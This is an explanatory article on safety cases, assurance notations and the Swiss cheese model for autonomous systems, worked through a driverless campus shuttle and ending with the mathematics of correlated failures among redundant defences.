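# Safety Cases and the Swiss Cheese Model in the Assurance of Autonomous and AI-Enabled Systems

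## What a safety case is and what the Swiss cheese model says

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Operators of nuclear plants, railways, oil platforms and military aircraft write safety cases, usually because a regulator or customer requires one before the system can run. Developers of driverless vehicles and AI models have begun to write them too. The Swiss cheese model, which the British psychologist James Reason developed from the late 1980s onwards, represents a system's defences as a row of cheese slices whose holes are weaknesses. An accident happens when the holes line up and a hazard passes through every slice.

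Dangerous systems rarely depend on a single defence, so whoever writes the safety case usually has to argue that several defences, none good enough alone, are good enough in combination. Reason's Swiss cheese model is relevant because it shows how that combination can fail.

### Hazard, risk and acceptable risk

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as a bus running with a faulty brake. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. The faulty brake is a hazard wherever the bus goes, but the risk is far greater outside a school than in an empty depot.

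The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), a standard for defence contractors, defines "safe" as freedom from unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm. Under this definition, safety is a matter of degree, and someone has to decide which levels of harm are intolerable.

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives numerical guidelines for this in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), which divides risks into three bands. A yearly chance of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public on whom others impose the risk, is unacceptable whatever the benefits, barring exceptional cases. A risk below 1 in a million a year is "broadly acceptable". Risks in between are tolerable under certain conditions. The upper limits seldom determine whether a risk is acceptable. In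 1999/2000 the death rate in construction was about 1 in 21,000, well below the limit for workers. Public feeling can matter more. After four young people died canoeing in Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain introduced licences for adventure activities even though the historic risk of death was low. In June 2025 HSE was moving the framework to web pages and did not intend to change its principles.

The main condition in the middle band is that the risk be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment. Whoever creates the risk weighs it against the money, time and trouble of reducing it further, and may stop only where that sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis is more lenient, since it lets people stop as soon as costs exceed benefits. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives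 two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously is not. For cases in between, HSE mostly relies on established good practice. A new technology may have none, in which case the developer has to compare the risk with the sacrifice directly.

HSE also warns its inspectors against asking for ever more barriers. They can require another barrier only if its cost is not grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. A risk that is ALARP will still sometimes end in harm, so an accident does not by itself prove that the safety case was wrong.

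### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument that explains why the evidence is enough. Suppose a manufacturer claims that its buses stop within eight metres from 20 km/h on a wet road. The evidence is a set of track tests on a new bus with fresh tyres. The argument has to explain why those results support the claim for a fleet in its third winter. This step is easy to skip because the test results look convincing without it.

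Large cases contain many such steps, and engineers often draw them in goal structuring notation (GSN), which breaks a top safety claim into smaller claims and ties each to its evidence. A good case also addresses defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them, such as a test engineer's finding that the brakes fade after ten hard stops. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, call for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning roughly that no remaining doubt would overturn the claim.

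The usual alternative to a safety case is a list of rules. The manufacturer runs the tests and follows the processes that a standard prescribes, an inspector checks that this was done, and the regulator approves the product. The committee that wrote the standard had reasons for thinking that products which pass would be safe, but the standard mostly leaves those reasons out. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) observes that standards essentially specify only the evidence, and that the chief novelty of an assurance case, of which a safety case is one type, is the explicit argument. That argument can be tailored to a system that no standards committee foresaw.

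British regulation has long tended to set goals rather than prescribe methods. HSE describes the Health and Safety at Work Act as setting out what employers and others must achieve, but not how. Safety cases became compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988. Hamilton's *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards* describes how the January 2005 edition of the Ministry of Defence's standard moved away from mandating specific processes and required suppliers to justify their systems with safety cases.

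This freedom makes safety cases harder to review. Two inspectors with the same checklist will mostly agree, but a reviewer of a safety case has to judge whether an argument holds, and a tired reviewer can miss a weak argument if it is fluently written. In practice the two approaches mix. For example, the Ministry of Defence accepts that compliance with recognised standards can sometimes be enough to meet safety requirements, provided the contractor documents this and the ministry agrees.

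The ministry expects work on a safety case to continue after approval, throughout the system's life. The safety case therefore relies on the organisation's safety management system, meaning its audited processes for finding, reducing and tracking risk, and on in-service monitoring, which collects and reports safety data after deployment.

### Reason's model

Reason (1990) set out the idea behind the Swiss cheese model in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, which does not use the cheese metaphor. The paper starts from disasters of the 1980s, including Bhopal, Chernobyl, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the King's Cross fire. Most of these systems had elaborate safety devices. Each disaster happened because several causes combined, each necessary but none sufficient on its own.

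Reason sorted the human causes into two kinds. An active failure is an unsafe act with immediate effect, typically by someone at the controls. A latent condition (Reason's term in 1990 was "latent failure") is a weakness that stays in the system until something triggers it, and it usually originates with designers, managers or regulators. The ferry Herald of Free Enterprise shows both. In 1987 its crew left Zeebrugge with the bow doors open, which was an active failure. The latent conditions were an undermanned, overworked crew and a management pressing hard for a tight schedule. On the day, an unusually high tide and an unsuitable berth had left the ship nose-down.

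Reason drew on data from the US Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which had traced 180 significant event reports from 1983–84 to 387 root causes. Reason counted at least 92% of the causes as man-made but attributed only about 8% to the operators. Different labels could have changed the second figure, which matches the share that the institute had labelled failure to follow procedures (16% of the 52% it classed as human performance problems).

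The diagram in the 1990 paper has five planes, one behind the other: senior decision makers, line management, preconditions such as skilled staff and reliable equipment, productive work, and defences. Only the last plane represents defences, while the other four show how poor decisions at the top of an organisation lead to unsafe acts further down. Reason compares latent failures to "resident pathogens" in a human body, but acknowledges that the comparison is "far from being a workable theory" and would fail if investigators could identify such failures only after an accident.

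Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, traced the model to a pub in 1987, where the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew overlapping planes on a napkin and Reason added the holes. Wreathall contributed the nuclear industry's "defence in depth", the practice of placing several barriers between a fault and a catastrophe. He also advised Reason to use the term "latent conditions", since a decision can create a weakness without being an error. Rob Lee, who headed Australia's air accident investigation bureau, proposed the Swiss cheese image in the early 1990s.

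The best-known version of the model comes from *Human error* (Reason, 2000), an article for doctors in the *BMJ*. In this version, each slice is one layer in a series of defences meant to stop a hazard from becoming an accident. Some layers are engineered, like alarms and automatic shutdowns, and others depend on people or procedures. Unlike the holes in real cheese, the holes in these layers are "continually opening, shutting, and shifting their location". A hole in one layer normally does no harm. Accidents usually happen only when holes in many layers line up, even if just for a moment.

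Active failures make holes that tend to close quickly. Latent conditions leave long-lasting holes, such as an alarm that nobody trusts, and create fatigue or understaffing that makes mistakes more likely. Latent conditions are the better target because managers can find and repair them in advance, whereas the exact form of the next active failure is hard to foresee. Reason compared active failures to mosquitoes, which people can swat one by one but which will keep coming until somebody drains the swamp of latent conditions where they breed.

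Neither text specifies how many layers a designer should build or how good each must be. The model was used to explain accidents that had already happened, but its row of slices also looks like a plan for arranging defences. AHRQ's *Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from the US health research agency, introduces the model as an illustration of what accident analyses reveal, but the slices it lists are precautions against operating on the wrong part of a patient. Oil and gas engineers, computer security teams and, during the Covid-19 pandemic, public health writers later used the picture as a guide to layering defences. Safety researchers still debate this use.

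### Three layers on a campus shuttle

This section uses the example of a driverless shuttle that carries students around a university campus, and considers a single hazard, in which the shuttle is on course to hit a pedestrian. The shuttle is run by an automated driving system (ADS), which is hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without a human. The ADS is meant to work on campus roads in daylight, without ice, at no more than 20 km/h. These conditions are its operational design domain (ODD).

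The shuttle has three layers of protection against this hazard. The main driving software detects people in its camera images and steers or brakes accordingly. A separate collision monitor, with its own computer and radar, brakes hard whenever something solid is within the stopping distance. A remote supervisor watches the camera feeds from several shuttles and can stop any of them.

Suppose each of the three layers misses one pedestrian in a hundred. Each layer's probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when needed, is then 0.01. If the failures are independent, meaning that a failure in one layer doesn't change the chance of failure in the others, all three layers miss the same pedestrian with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

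Suppose a low winter sun shines into the cameras. The software misses the pedestrian, and the supervisor, who is looking at the same pictures, sees only glare. This is a common-cause failure, in which several layers fail from one shared cause. In the extreme case, the supervisor misses exactly the pedestrians that the software misses. The shuttle then has only two layers in effect, and the figure is one in ten thousand, even though neither the software nor the supervisor has become any worse on its own.

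A safety case for the shuttle will almost certainly include the claim that the three layers together reduce the risk enough. Testing each layer separately, however well, cannot establish this. Whoever writes the case must also argue that the holes coincide rarely enough, if at all, and the diagram doesn't help with that. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, whose objections Larouzee and Le Coze review, complained that the model assumes the barriers are independent. Reason's own examples show that this assumption can be wrong. At Chernobyl, the operators switched off one safety system after another, so a single course of action opened holes in several layers.

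The safety case is also a layer, because its author and an independent reviewer can each catch dangerous flaws before the shuttle carries anyone. The Ministry of Defence uses an auditor from a separate organisation for this review. But if the author overlooks low sun, a reviewer who works from the author's list of hazards is likely to miss it too, which is another common-cause failure. A safety case can also do harm by reassuring people. Reason noted in 1990 that managers with a bad safety record often blame careless operators and back this up by listing the safety devices they have installed, which blocks the search for better remedies. A safety case that nobody challenges can become that kind of list.

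### Why learned components are hard to assure

Of the three layers, the main driving software is probably the hardest to make a safety argument for, because its developers trained it on examples instead of writing out its rules. Conventional assurance begins with a specification and checks that the system meets it. Nobody can write a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like, because pedestrians may use wheelchairs, wear costumes or carry mattresses. The Ministry of Defence normally expects contractors to trace safety requirements through to the parts of the system that implement them. Its standard states that this may not be possible with machine learning, in which case the contractor must supply another argument.

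The environment is also hard to cover with tests. A narrow ODD helps, but a campus still has open days, building works and new kinds of scooter, and tests include only the situations that testers imagined or happened to meet.

Developers may retrain the software every few weeks, and a new version can fail in cases that the old one handled. Evidence about the old version supports the new one only if somebody can argue that it carries over. An update can also move the holes in the software's layer so that they line up with the holes in another. The software might miss fewer pedestrians overall, but if the ones it still misses are now the same ones that the radar misses, the shuttle as a whole could be more dangerous than before.

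Evidence on how well layers and safety cases work comes from probability theory, experiments on software and people, test mileage, and operating records. The rest comes from accident inquiries, studies of how engineers write and review safety cases, and regulators' requirements.

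## How the argument for an autonomous system is built

### Two notations

An argument that covers every hazard of a vehicle is hard to follow in prose. Goal structuring notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the early 1990s, presents it as a diagram. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines six main elements.

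| Element | Drawn as | What it holds | Example for the campus shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim, written as a full sentence | The collision monitor brakes in time for at least 99 pedestrians in 100 |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How the goals below support the goal above | Argue over each hazard in turn |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence | Report on the radar braking tests |
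| Context | Rounded box | Information that fixes the scope or meaning of a claim | Campus roads, daylight, no ice, up to 20 km/h |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported | The university keeps other motor traffic off the route |
| Justification | Oval marked J | The author's reason for choosing a claim or strategy | The regulator accepts arguments split by hazard |

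Solid-headed arrows lead from a goal to whatever supports it, and hollow-headed arrows lead to context, assumptions and justifications. The rules forbid loops, so no claim can support itself. An assumption applies to the whole argument below the goal it is attached to. A hollow diamond marks a claim that the author has not yet supported.

A strategy only describes a step in the argument. An author who draws two goals under a third is asserting that those two are enough to support it, whether or not a strategy box explains why. A tidy diagram can therefore contain a bad argument, and the club warns that using GSN does not make an argument true.

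The main alternative is claims-arguments-evidence notation (CAE). Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) use it in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, written at the London consultancy Adelard for the UK's defence research laboratory. Engineers build a CAE case from five standard steps: splitting a claim into parts, making a vague claim precise, replacing a claim about one thing with a claim about an equivalent thing, calculating or proving a result, and attaching evidence. Each step has a side claim that justifies it. For example, an engineer who tests one shuttle and draws a conclusion about a fleet of six uses the replacement step. The side claim is that all six are alike in every respect that matters to the test.

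### The shuttle's argument

The top claim for the campus shuttle could be that it is acceptably safe to carry passengers. The context has to include the ODD and a definition of "acceptably safe", such as a maximum yearly risk of death for someone who crosses the route every day. In outline, the argument might look like this:

- The shuttle is acceptably safe to carry passengers on the campus.
  - The developer has identified every significant hazard.
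  - The risk of the shuttle hitting a pedestrian is acceptably low.
    - The driving software misses no more than one pedestrian in a hundred. (Evidence: track tests and recorded camera images.)
    - The collision monitor misses no more than one in a hundred. (Evidence: radar braking tests with dummies.)
    - The remote supervisor fails to stop the shuttle in time for no more than one in a hundred. (Evidence: unannounced drills.)
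    - The three layers rarely fail from a shared cause. (Evidence: a search for common causes, and tests with every layer running.)
  - The risk of hard braking injuring a passenger is acceptably low.
  - The shuttle stays acceptably safe if it leaves its ODD.

Splitting the argument by hazard works only if the list of hazards is complete. The Safety-Critical Systems Club uses "All credible hazards have been identified" as its example of an assumption. That is a lot to assume for a new kind of vehicle, so the outline includes it as a claim that needs its own evidence.

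The hazards also interact. If engineers make the collision monitor more sensitive, it will miss fewer pedestrians but brake more often for drifting plastic bags, and each unnecessary stop can throw a standing passenger. The evidence for the claims about both hazards therefore has to come from the same monitor settings.

It is easy to collect evidence that doesn't quite match the claim. The claim here is that the supervisor will stop the shuttle in time. Drills that record only whether the supervisor noticed the pedestrian don't support it, because they don't measure how long the supervisor took to respond, and at 20 km/h the shuttle covers about 5.6 metres every second. Drills with a single camera feed don't support it either if the job involves watching several.

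In principle, the developer could test the whole shuttle instead of each layer separately. But supporting a miss rate of one in a million with 95% confidence takes about 3 million representative encounters without a miss, compared with about 300 for a rate of one in a hundred. Arguing layer by layer makes the testing feasible, but only if the claim about shared causes holds.

Evidence for that claim starts with a search for what the layers have in common. The software and the supervisor share cameras, and all three layers might also share a power supply. If a parked van hides a child, all three layers miss the child, since neither cameras nor radar can see through the van. Testers who examine one layer at a time could record this as three separate misses, so the developer also has to stage encounters with all the layers running, concentrating on the conditions the search found. The remedy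 for the van may be to slow down beside parked vehicles, because another sensor in the same place would also miss the child.

### SACE: the whole vehicle

York researchers have also published detailed guidance on what such an argument should contain. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight stages of work. Each stage ends with a GSN pattern, a partly blank argument that the developer fills in. The guidance covers a single system up to deployment.

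SACE takes a definition of "sufficiently safe" as an input, but there may not be one. Hawkins and colleagues cite a UK Law Commission consultation on how safe a driverless car should be. None of the three standards it offered won a majority: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident, or safer than the average driver.

The top-level pattern splits the argument first by whether the system is operating inside or outside its intended conditions, then by hazard. This makes the last claim in the shuttle outline much more prominent.

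**Operating context.** The developer describes what the system does by itself and the conditions in which it will operate. (SACE's general term for the ODD is "operational domain model".) The difficulty is choosing the level of detail. In the guidance's example of a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, an entry for "people" is too coarse because children and adults differ in ways that affect safety. Too much detail produces more combinations than anyone can analyse.

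Analysts identify hazardous scenarios by comparing the real state of the world with the shuttle's model of it at each decision the shuttle makes. If a person is in the path and the shuttle does not detect them, continuing will cause a collision. If the shuttle detects a person who is not there, a sudden stop can cause a rear-end crash. This systematic search, together with an independent review or simulation, is the evidence that the list of hazards is complete.

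In the **safe operating concept**, the developer writes safety requirements for the whole vehicle's behaviour as seen from outside. These cover keeping a safe distance, for example, but not brake pressure. The concept can also include a reduced domain for use after a fault. For example, a passenger shuttle that loses its long-range sensors may continue at low speed on its short-range sensors until it has taken its passengers somewhere safe.

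**Requirements.** Engineers turn these into requirements for subsystems and then for components, and must justify that each step preserves the original intent. Suppose the shuttle must stop before reaching a pedestrian. If the software takes half a second to react and the brakes slow the vehicle at 4 metres per second squared, the software has to detect people at least 7 metres away. If a wet road allows only 2.5 metres per second squared, the distance becomes 9 metres. The software requirement therefore depends on an assumption about the road surface, which the software team may never have seen.

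The developer explains how each level of the design copes with faults and surprises. Redundancy is the usual answer, but Hawkins and colleagues warn that identical components given the same inputs will fail in the same way. The components therefore have to be diverse, for instance built by different teams or from different specifications. The guidance notes that diversity is particularly hard to achieve in software.

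**Hazardous failures.** A design can meet every requirement and still do something else that is dangerous. Analysts look for such failures by applying prompt words, such as "less" (it detects fewer objects than are present) or "erroneous but credible", to each component. In one example from the guidance, which closely resembles the low-sun problem on the campus, a passenger shuttle uses cameras to judge its distance from the footpath. The cameras work poorly in strong, low sunlight, so the shuttle may drive too close to the path. Developers can respond by changing the design, restricting where and when the system operates, or adding requirements. They have to repeat the analysis after a design change.

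**Operation outside the context.** The shuttle needs to recognise when it is leaving its ODD, and often it can't measure the boundary directly. A car whose ODD limits rainfall, for example, might treat its automatic wipers switching to rapid mode as a sign that it has reached that limit. The developer also needs to plan what the shuttle does outside the boundary. It could hand over to a person, but Hawkins and colleagues report that drivers can take about 35 seconds to stabilise a car's steering after taking control. In that time the campus shuttle would travel nearly 200 metres. Its supervisor only has to stop it, which is quicker, but people are poor at monitoring a machine that rarely requires intervention.

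Verification, the final stage, checks the system against its requirements, and every method has a weakness that the argument must address. Road tests sample only a few of the situations the vehicle could meet. Simulations can cover many more, but the developer has to show that they resemble the real world. In formal verification, engineers prove mathematically that a model of the system always has some property, but they then have to argue that the model matches the vehicle.

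SACE assumes that the developer already has a conventional safety process that looks for common-cause failures throughout, and its top-level pattern contains no separate claim about them. A developer could therefore complete the pattern without stating the claim that the shuttle's numbers depend on.

### AMLAS: the learned component

For components that use machine learning, SACE relies on companion guidance, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) applies AMLAS to the example of a car that has to recognise stop signs.

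The first of AMLAS's six stages defines the component's role, its surroundings and the safety requirements it must meet. For a car's stop-sign detector, the calculation starts from how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver, and how many signs the car will meet. It then takes account of the camera's frame rate and the car's stopping distance. The detector must therefore find a stop sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres. Further requirements limit false detections to under 1% per frame and position errors to 1.2 metres.

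These figures make sense only in combination with the rest of the car. At 30 frames a second, a 1% rate of false detections would allow a phantom stop sign about every three seconds, so the decision software has to ignore isolated detections. Whether 95% detection is enough depends on how the misses are distributed. If they were scattered at random, the chance of missing a sign in ten consecutive frames would be about one in ten trillion, but glare or an overhanging branch can hide a sign in all ten.

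In the second stage the developer turns the safety requirements into ones that suit a learned model. Paterson and colleagues require a "mean average precision" of at least 0.90, a single score that combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are correct and how well it locates them. Strength in two of these can hide a weakness in the third, so the developer must show that a model which reaches 0.90 also meets the original requirements. The model must reach the score across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. These ranges give 1,728 combinations, many of which will be rare in any collection of road images.

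Data comes next, since the examples largely take the place of a written specification. The developer justifies four properties:

- **Relevance**: images from another country's roads may not represent the intended ones.
- **Completeness**: the images cover the conditions in the requirements.
- **Accuracy**: the people labelling the images draw boxes in the right places.
- **Balance**: there are enough examples of each class, including rare and dangerous cases.

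For the shuttle, balance might mean gathering far more images of wheelchair users than a random day on the campus would supply.

In the fourth stage, training, the developer explains how the chosen type of model and training method lead to a model that meets the requirements. In the fifth, verification, testers try the finished model on data that was not in the training set. Good results are much weaker evidence if the development team has already seen the verification data and tuned the model to it. In the last stage, deployment, the developer has to check that the component meets its requirements once installed. A detector that passed on recorded images can still fail on the vehicle, for example because its camera sits lower than the one that recorded the images or because the onboard computer drops frames.

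The method's scoping argument assumes that the wider safety process has given the component the right requirements, so an error made in SACE carries over into the argument for the component. Paterson and colleagues designed the method mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before deployment, not for large language models. They report its use in healthcare, automotive and aerospace projects.

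### A simple monitor for a learned component

Even with good evidence at every stage, it can be hard to argue that a learned component is reliable enough by itself. A common alternative is to let the component control the system and add a simpler monitor that intervenes when something is wrong. The developer can then base much of the argument on the monitor, which engineers can specify and test by conventional means.

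Bloomfield and colleagues provide a template for this arrangement with three guards. An environmental guard monitors the conditions around the system, a health guard monitors the system's state, and a behaviour guard monitors what the system does. If a guard detects a problem, it triggers a recovery action. On the shuttle, the environmental guard could be a light sensor, the health guard could be a check for dropped camera frames, and the behaviour guard could be the collision monitor.

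The pattern assumes, among other things, that somebody can express the danger in terms simple enough to check. "Brake if something solid is within the stopping distance" is simple enough, but "Slow down if that child looks about to run into the road" would probably need another learned component, with the same problems as the first. SACE likewise identifies setting the bounds on acceptable behaviour as one of the biggest challenges in using monitors.

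The argument also assumes that the monitor still works when the learned component fails. Hawkins and colleagues call for the two to be independent but allow the monitor to use the same inputs. That would be a mistake for the shuttle, because if the monitor relied on the cameras instead of radar, low sun would blind both the monitor and the learned component, however different their software.

There must also be a safe recovery action and enough time to take it. Stopping is usually safe at 20 km/h on a campus, but less so if the vehicle blocks the entrance to a fire station. Together, the guards must cover the dangerous cases, which Bloomfield and colleagues make a separate side claim. Finally, the learned component must still be fairly reliable. A monitor that misses one error in a hundred is adequate if the software makes one dangerous error a year, but not if it makes ten a day.

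### Looking for reasons to doubt

A developer who expects the shuttle to be safe will tend to find evidence that it is. The main remedy is to search deliberately for defeaters. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, such as a video of the shuttle failing to brake for a wheelchair. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the support for a claim is inadequate. For example, if every test dummy wore a bright jacket, the shuttle might still detect people in dark coats, but the tests don't show that it does.

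Recent versions of GSN can show challenges to an argument. A dashed arrow represents a challenge, and a cross marks any element or link that the challenge defeats. A challenge can itself be challenged. Reviewers have to choose carefully which part of the argument to challenge. If the report on the brightly dressed dummies is accurate, for example, they should challenge the link between the report and the claim. The Adelard team held two workshops with defence staff and outside experts from the United States and Germany to find defeaters for its templates.

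Eliminative argumentation, which John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, makes this search the basis of the whole case. Confidence grows as engineers identify reasons for doubt, called defeaters, and eliminate them. If the open question is what happens in the rain, ten tests in the rain might settle it, while two hundred more on a dry track would add little. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein express confidence as the number of defeaters eliminated out of the number identified, so nine out of twelve means that three remain. The result depends on how finely the team divides up its doubts, and a team that identifies only two defeaters and eliminates both gets a perfect score.

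Assurance 2.0, the method of Bloomfield and Rushby, combines defeaters with stricter rules for the argument itself. Authors have to resolve doubts until none could overturn the claim. They also have to weigh evidence by comparing how probable it would be if the claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false. For example, if a shuttle with good wet-weather brakes has a 95% chance of passing the dry-track tests and one with bad wet-weather brakes has a 90% chance, passing is only weak evidence that the brakes work in the wet. Passing a test in the rain that only 5% of bad shuttles pass would be far stronger evidence. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) adds that authors can combine alternative arguments for the same claim so that the claim depends on fewer assumptions.

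The search for defeaters has no natural end. It also depends on a case that already addresses the right topics, and according to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), Assurance 2.0 has no standard way of breaking down the top claim that would ensure this. A large case may collect more defeaters than its authors can track, a problem that *Defeater Cards* (2026) addresses. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) warns that claims written early in a project, in the hope of supporting them later, can become self-fulfilling unless somebody also looks for evidence against them.

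### Putting a number on confidence

A regulator reviewing a finished safety case has to decide whether the remaining doubt is small enough. Many researchers have tried to calculate that doubt by assigning a degree of confidence to each piece of evidence and combining the figures step by step up to the top claim.

Some methods for quantifying confidence in a safety case use Bayesian networks, in which the probability of each claim depends on the claims below it. An expert has to supply these conditional probabilities, and a claim with four supporting claims needs 16 of them, one for each combination of true and false. Other methods use Dempster–Shafer theory or the related subjective logic, which distinguish ignorance from disbelief. A subjective-logic opinion consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. A common rule converts *r* successes and *s* failures into a belief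 of *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), a disbelief of *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2) and an uncertainty of 2/(*r* + *s* + 2). If the collision monitor passes all 98 tests, belief is 0.98 and uncertainty is 0.02. Before any tests, uncertainty is 1, which seems a fairer description of knowing nothing than a 50% probability.

NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway (2017) examined twelve proposals in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. The proposals were mostly supported by a worked example in which the calculation gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway changed details of those examples and showed that the techniques could also give implausible answers. They knew of little evidence that any of the techniques would be trustworthy when working engineers used them, and concluded that all of them needed further validation before anyone used them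 to help decide whether a critical system should enter service.

Suppose the shuttle's safety case covers 30 hazards, with complete confidence about 29 of them and no evidence about pedestrians. Averaging the confidence figures gives 97%, even though the shuttle should not be allowed near pedestrians. Multiplying them gives zero, which is right here, but multiplication can understate confidence in a large case. A hundred claims at 99% each come out at 37%, so documenting the argument in more detail can make the system appear less safe. Multiplication also treats the doubts as independent, though many of them may stem from one bad assumption.

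Bloomfield and Rushby's answer is to check the logic before considering probabilities. Reviewers first confirm that each step of the argument holds and that no defeater is unanswered. A case with nothing about pedestrians would fail at this stage, whatever its average. A cautious way to handle the probabilities is to add up the doubts. If four claims together establish a fifth and each of the four has a 1% chance of being false, the chance that the fifth is unsupported is at most 4%, however the errors are related. With a hundred such claims, the limit reaches 100% and is no longer useful.

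Other researchers have continued to refine the calculations. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) proposes a way to revise confidence while the system is running, which could at least show when operating experience contradicts a figure. But NASA's objection was mainly about validation, and a new technique doesn't answer it without evidence that high scores correlate with safe systems. Such evidence would be hard to gather because serious accidents are rare and most cases are written for systems that turn out to be fairly safe. Bloomfield and colleagues call the calculation of confidence "very much a research topic" and expect many cases to rely on judgement. The numbers are a poor basis for approving a vehicle, though they may still be useful for finding the weakest part of an argument.

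### What remains open for AI-based systems

Doubts have to be identified before better calculations can help with them. In *Closing the gaps*, Burton and McDermid (2023) sort the doubts about automated driving by where they arise. Specification uncertainty concerns what the system should do, including how much risk is tolerable. Technical uncertainty concerns how its components will perform, such as how the software will respond to a new kind of scooter. Assurance uncertainty concerns the safety argument, including whether it will remain valid as the system and its surroundings change.

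The first kind contributes to the others. People want a shuttle to drive considerately, and a human driver knows roughly what that means near a group of drunk students or a funeral. Burton and McDermid call the difference between such intentions and the explicit specification the "semantic gap". The gap widens as decisions move from people to machines. Tests against the specification cannot reveal it, because a shuttle can pass every test and still behave badly in a situation the specification leaves out.

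They also argue that some dangerous combinations of conditions will inevitably remain unknown at deployment, so a system has to cope with events its designers did not foresee. Their proposals cover machine learning that performs specific tasks in a well-defined setting, but not vehicles in which a single model handles everything from camera image to steering. Such a vehicle may have no separate pedestrian detector to examine with a method like AMLAS.

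*Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) still finds gaps between what developers can show for AI-based systems and for conventional safety-critical ones. It identifies several extensions to established methods that, in combination, "may go some way" towards reducing these gaps. For the shuttle, one partial measure would be to slow down whenever the cameras and radar disagree. The developer wouldn't need to know every possible cause of disagreement, but the measure wouldn't help if both missed the same person.

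## The probability that several defences fail together

The simplest way to estimate how often the cameras and the radar will miss the same person is the product rule, which multiplies their miss rates. This rule produced the figure of one pedestrian in a million missed by all three shuttle layers, each of which misses one in a hundred.

The chance that two layers both fail is the chance that one fails multiplied by the chance that the other fails *when the first has failed*. Multiplying their overall failure rates gives the right answer only if one layer's failure does not change the chance that the other fails. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, note that hardware designers had long relied on this independence, assuming that their components shared no design faults and broke down mainly through separate wear.

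If layers fail independently, their failure probabilities can be multiplied, so six layers that each fail one time in ten would all fail together one time in a million. An engineer could then build a very reliable system from unreliable parts. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, call such results "largely mathematical curiosities" because complete independence rarely, if ever, occurs.

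### Some encounters are harder than others

Suppose the shuttle's developer asks two teams to write pedestrian detectors from the same specification. The teams never speak to each other, and either detector can stop the shuttle. Eckhardt and Lee showed that the detectors may not fail independently even though the teams worked independently.

In their model, each program is a random draw from all the programs that such teams might write. A demand is an occasion on which the layer has to act, which for the shuttle is an encounter with a pedestrian. Each demand is a random draw from those that occur in use. Every encounter *x* has a difficulty θ(*x*), the proportion of possible programs that would fail on it.

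For one particular encounter, the two detectors do fail independently, so the chance that both miss is θ(*x*)². Over all encounters, the chance is the average of θ². The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, which gives:

P(both miss) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The product rule gives only the first term and omits the variance. Variance is never negative, so the rule underestimates the probability that the defences fail together unless the variance is zero, which requires every encounter to be equally difficult.

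The error can be large. Suppose each detector misses with probability 0.001 on 99% of encounters and with probability 0.5 on the remaining 1%, which are harder, perhaps because the person is seen against low sun.

- The average miss rate of one detector is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5, or about 0.006.
- The product rule predicts that both miss with probability 0.006², or about 0.000036.
- The true probability is 0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.5², or about 0.0025.

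The second detector reduces the miss rate from 0.006 to 0.0025, which is useful, but the result is still about 70 times the rate calculated with the product rule. If one detector misses someone, there is an 83% chance that the encounter was a hard one, and so a 42% chance that the other detector misses too.

A third detector of the same kind only halves the figure, to about 0.00125, because nearly all the remaining failures occur in the hard encounters, and the new detector misses half of those. The product rule would have given about 0.0000002. Making all the detectors perfect on the easy 99% would hardly lower the figure. Two detectors that missed a quarter of the hard encounters instead of half would lower it to about 0.0006, so the developer should spend the money on improving detection in hard encounters.

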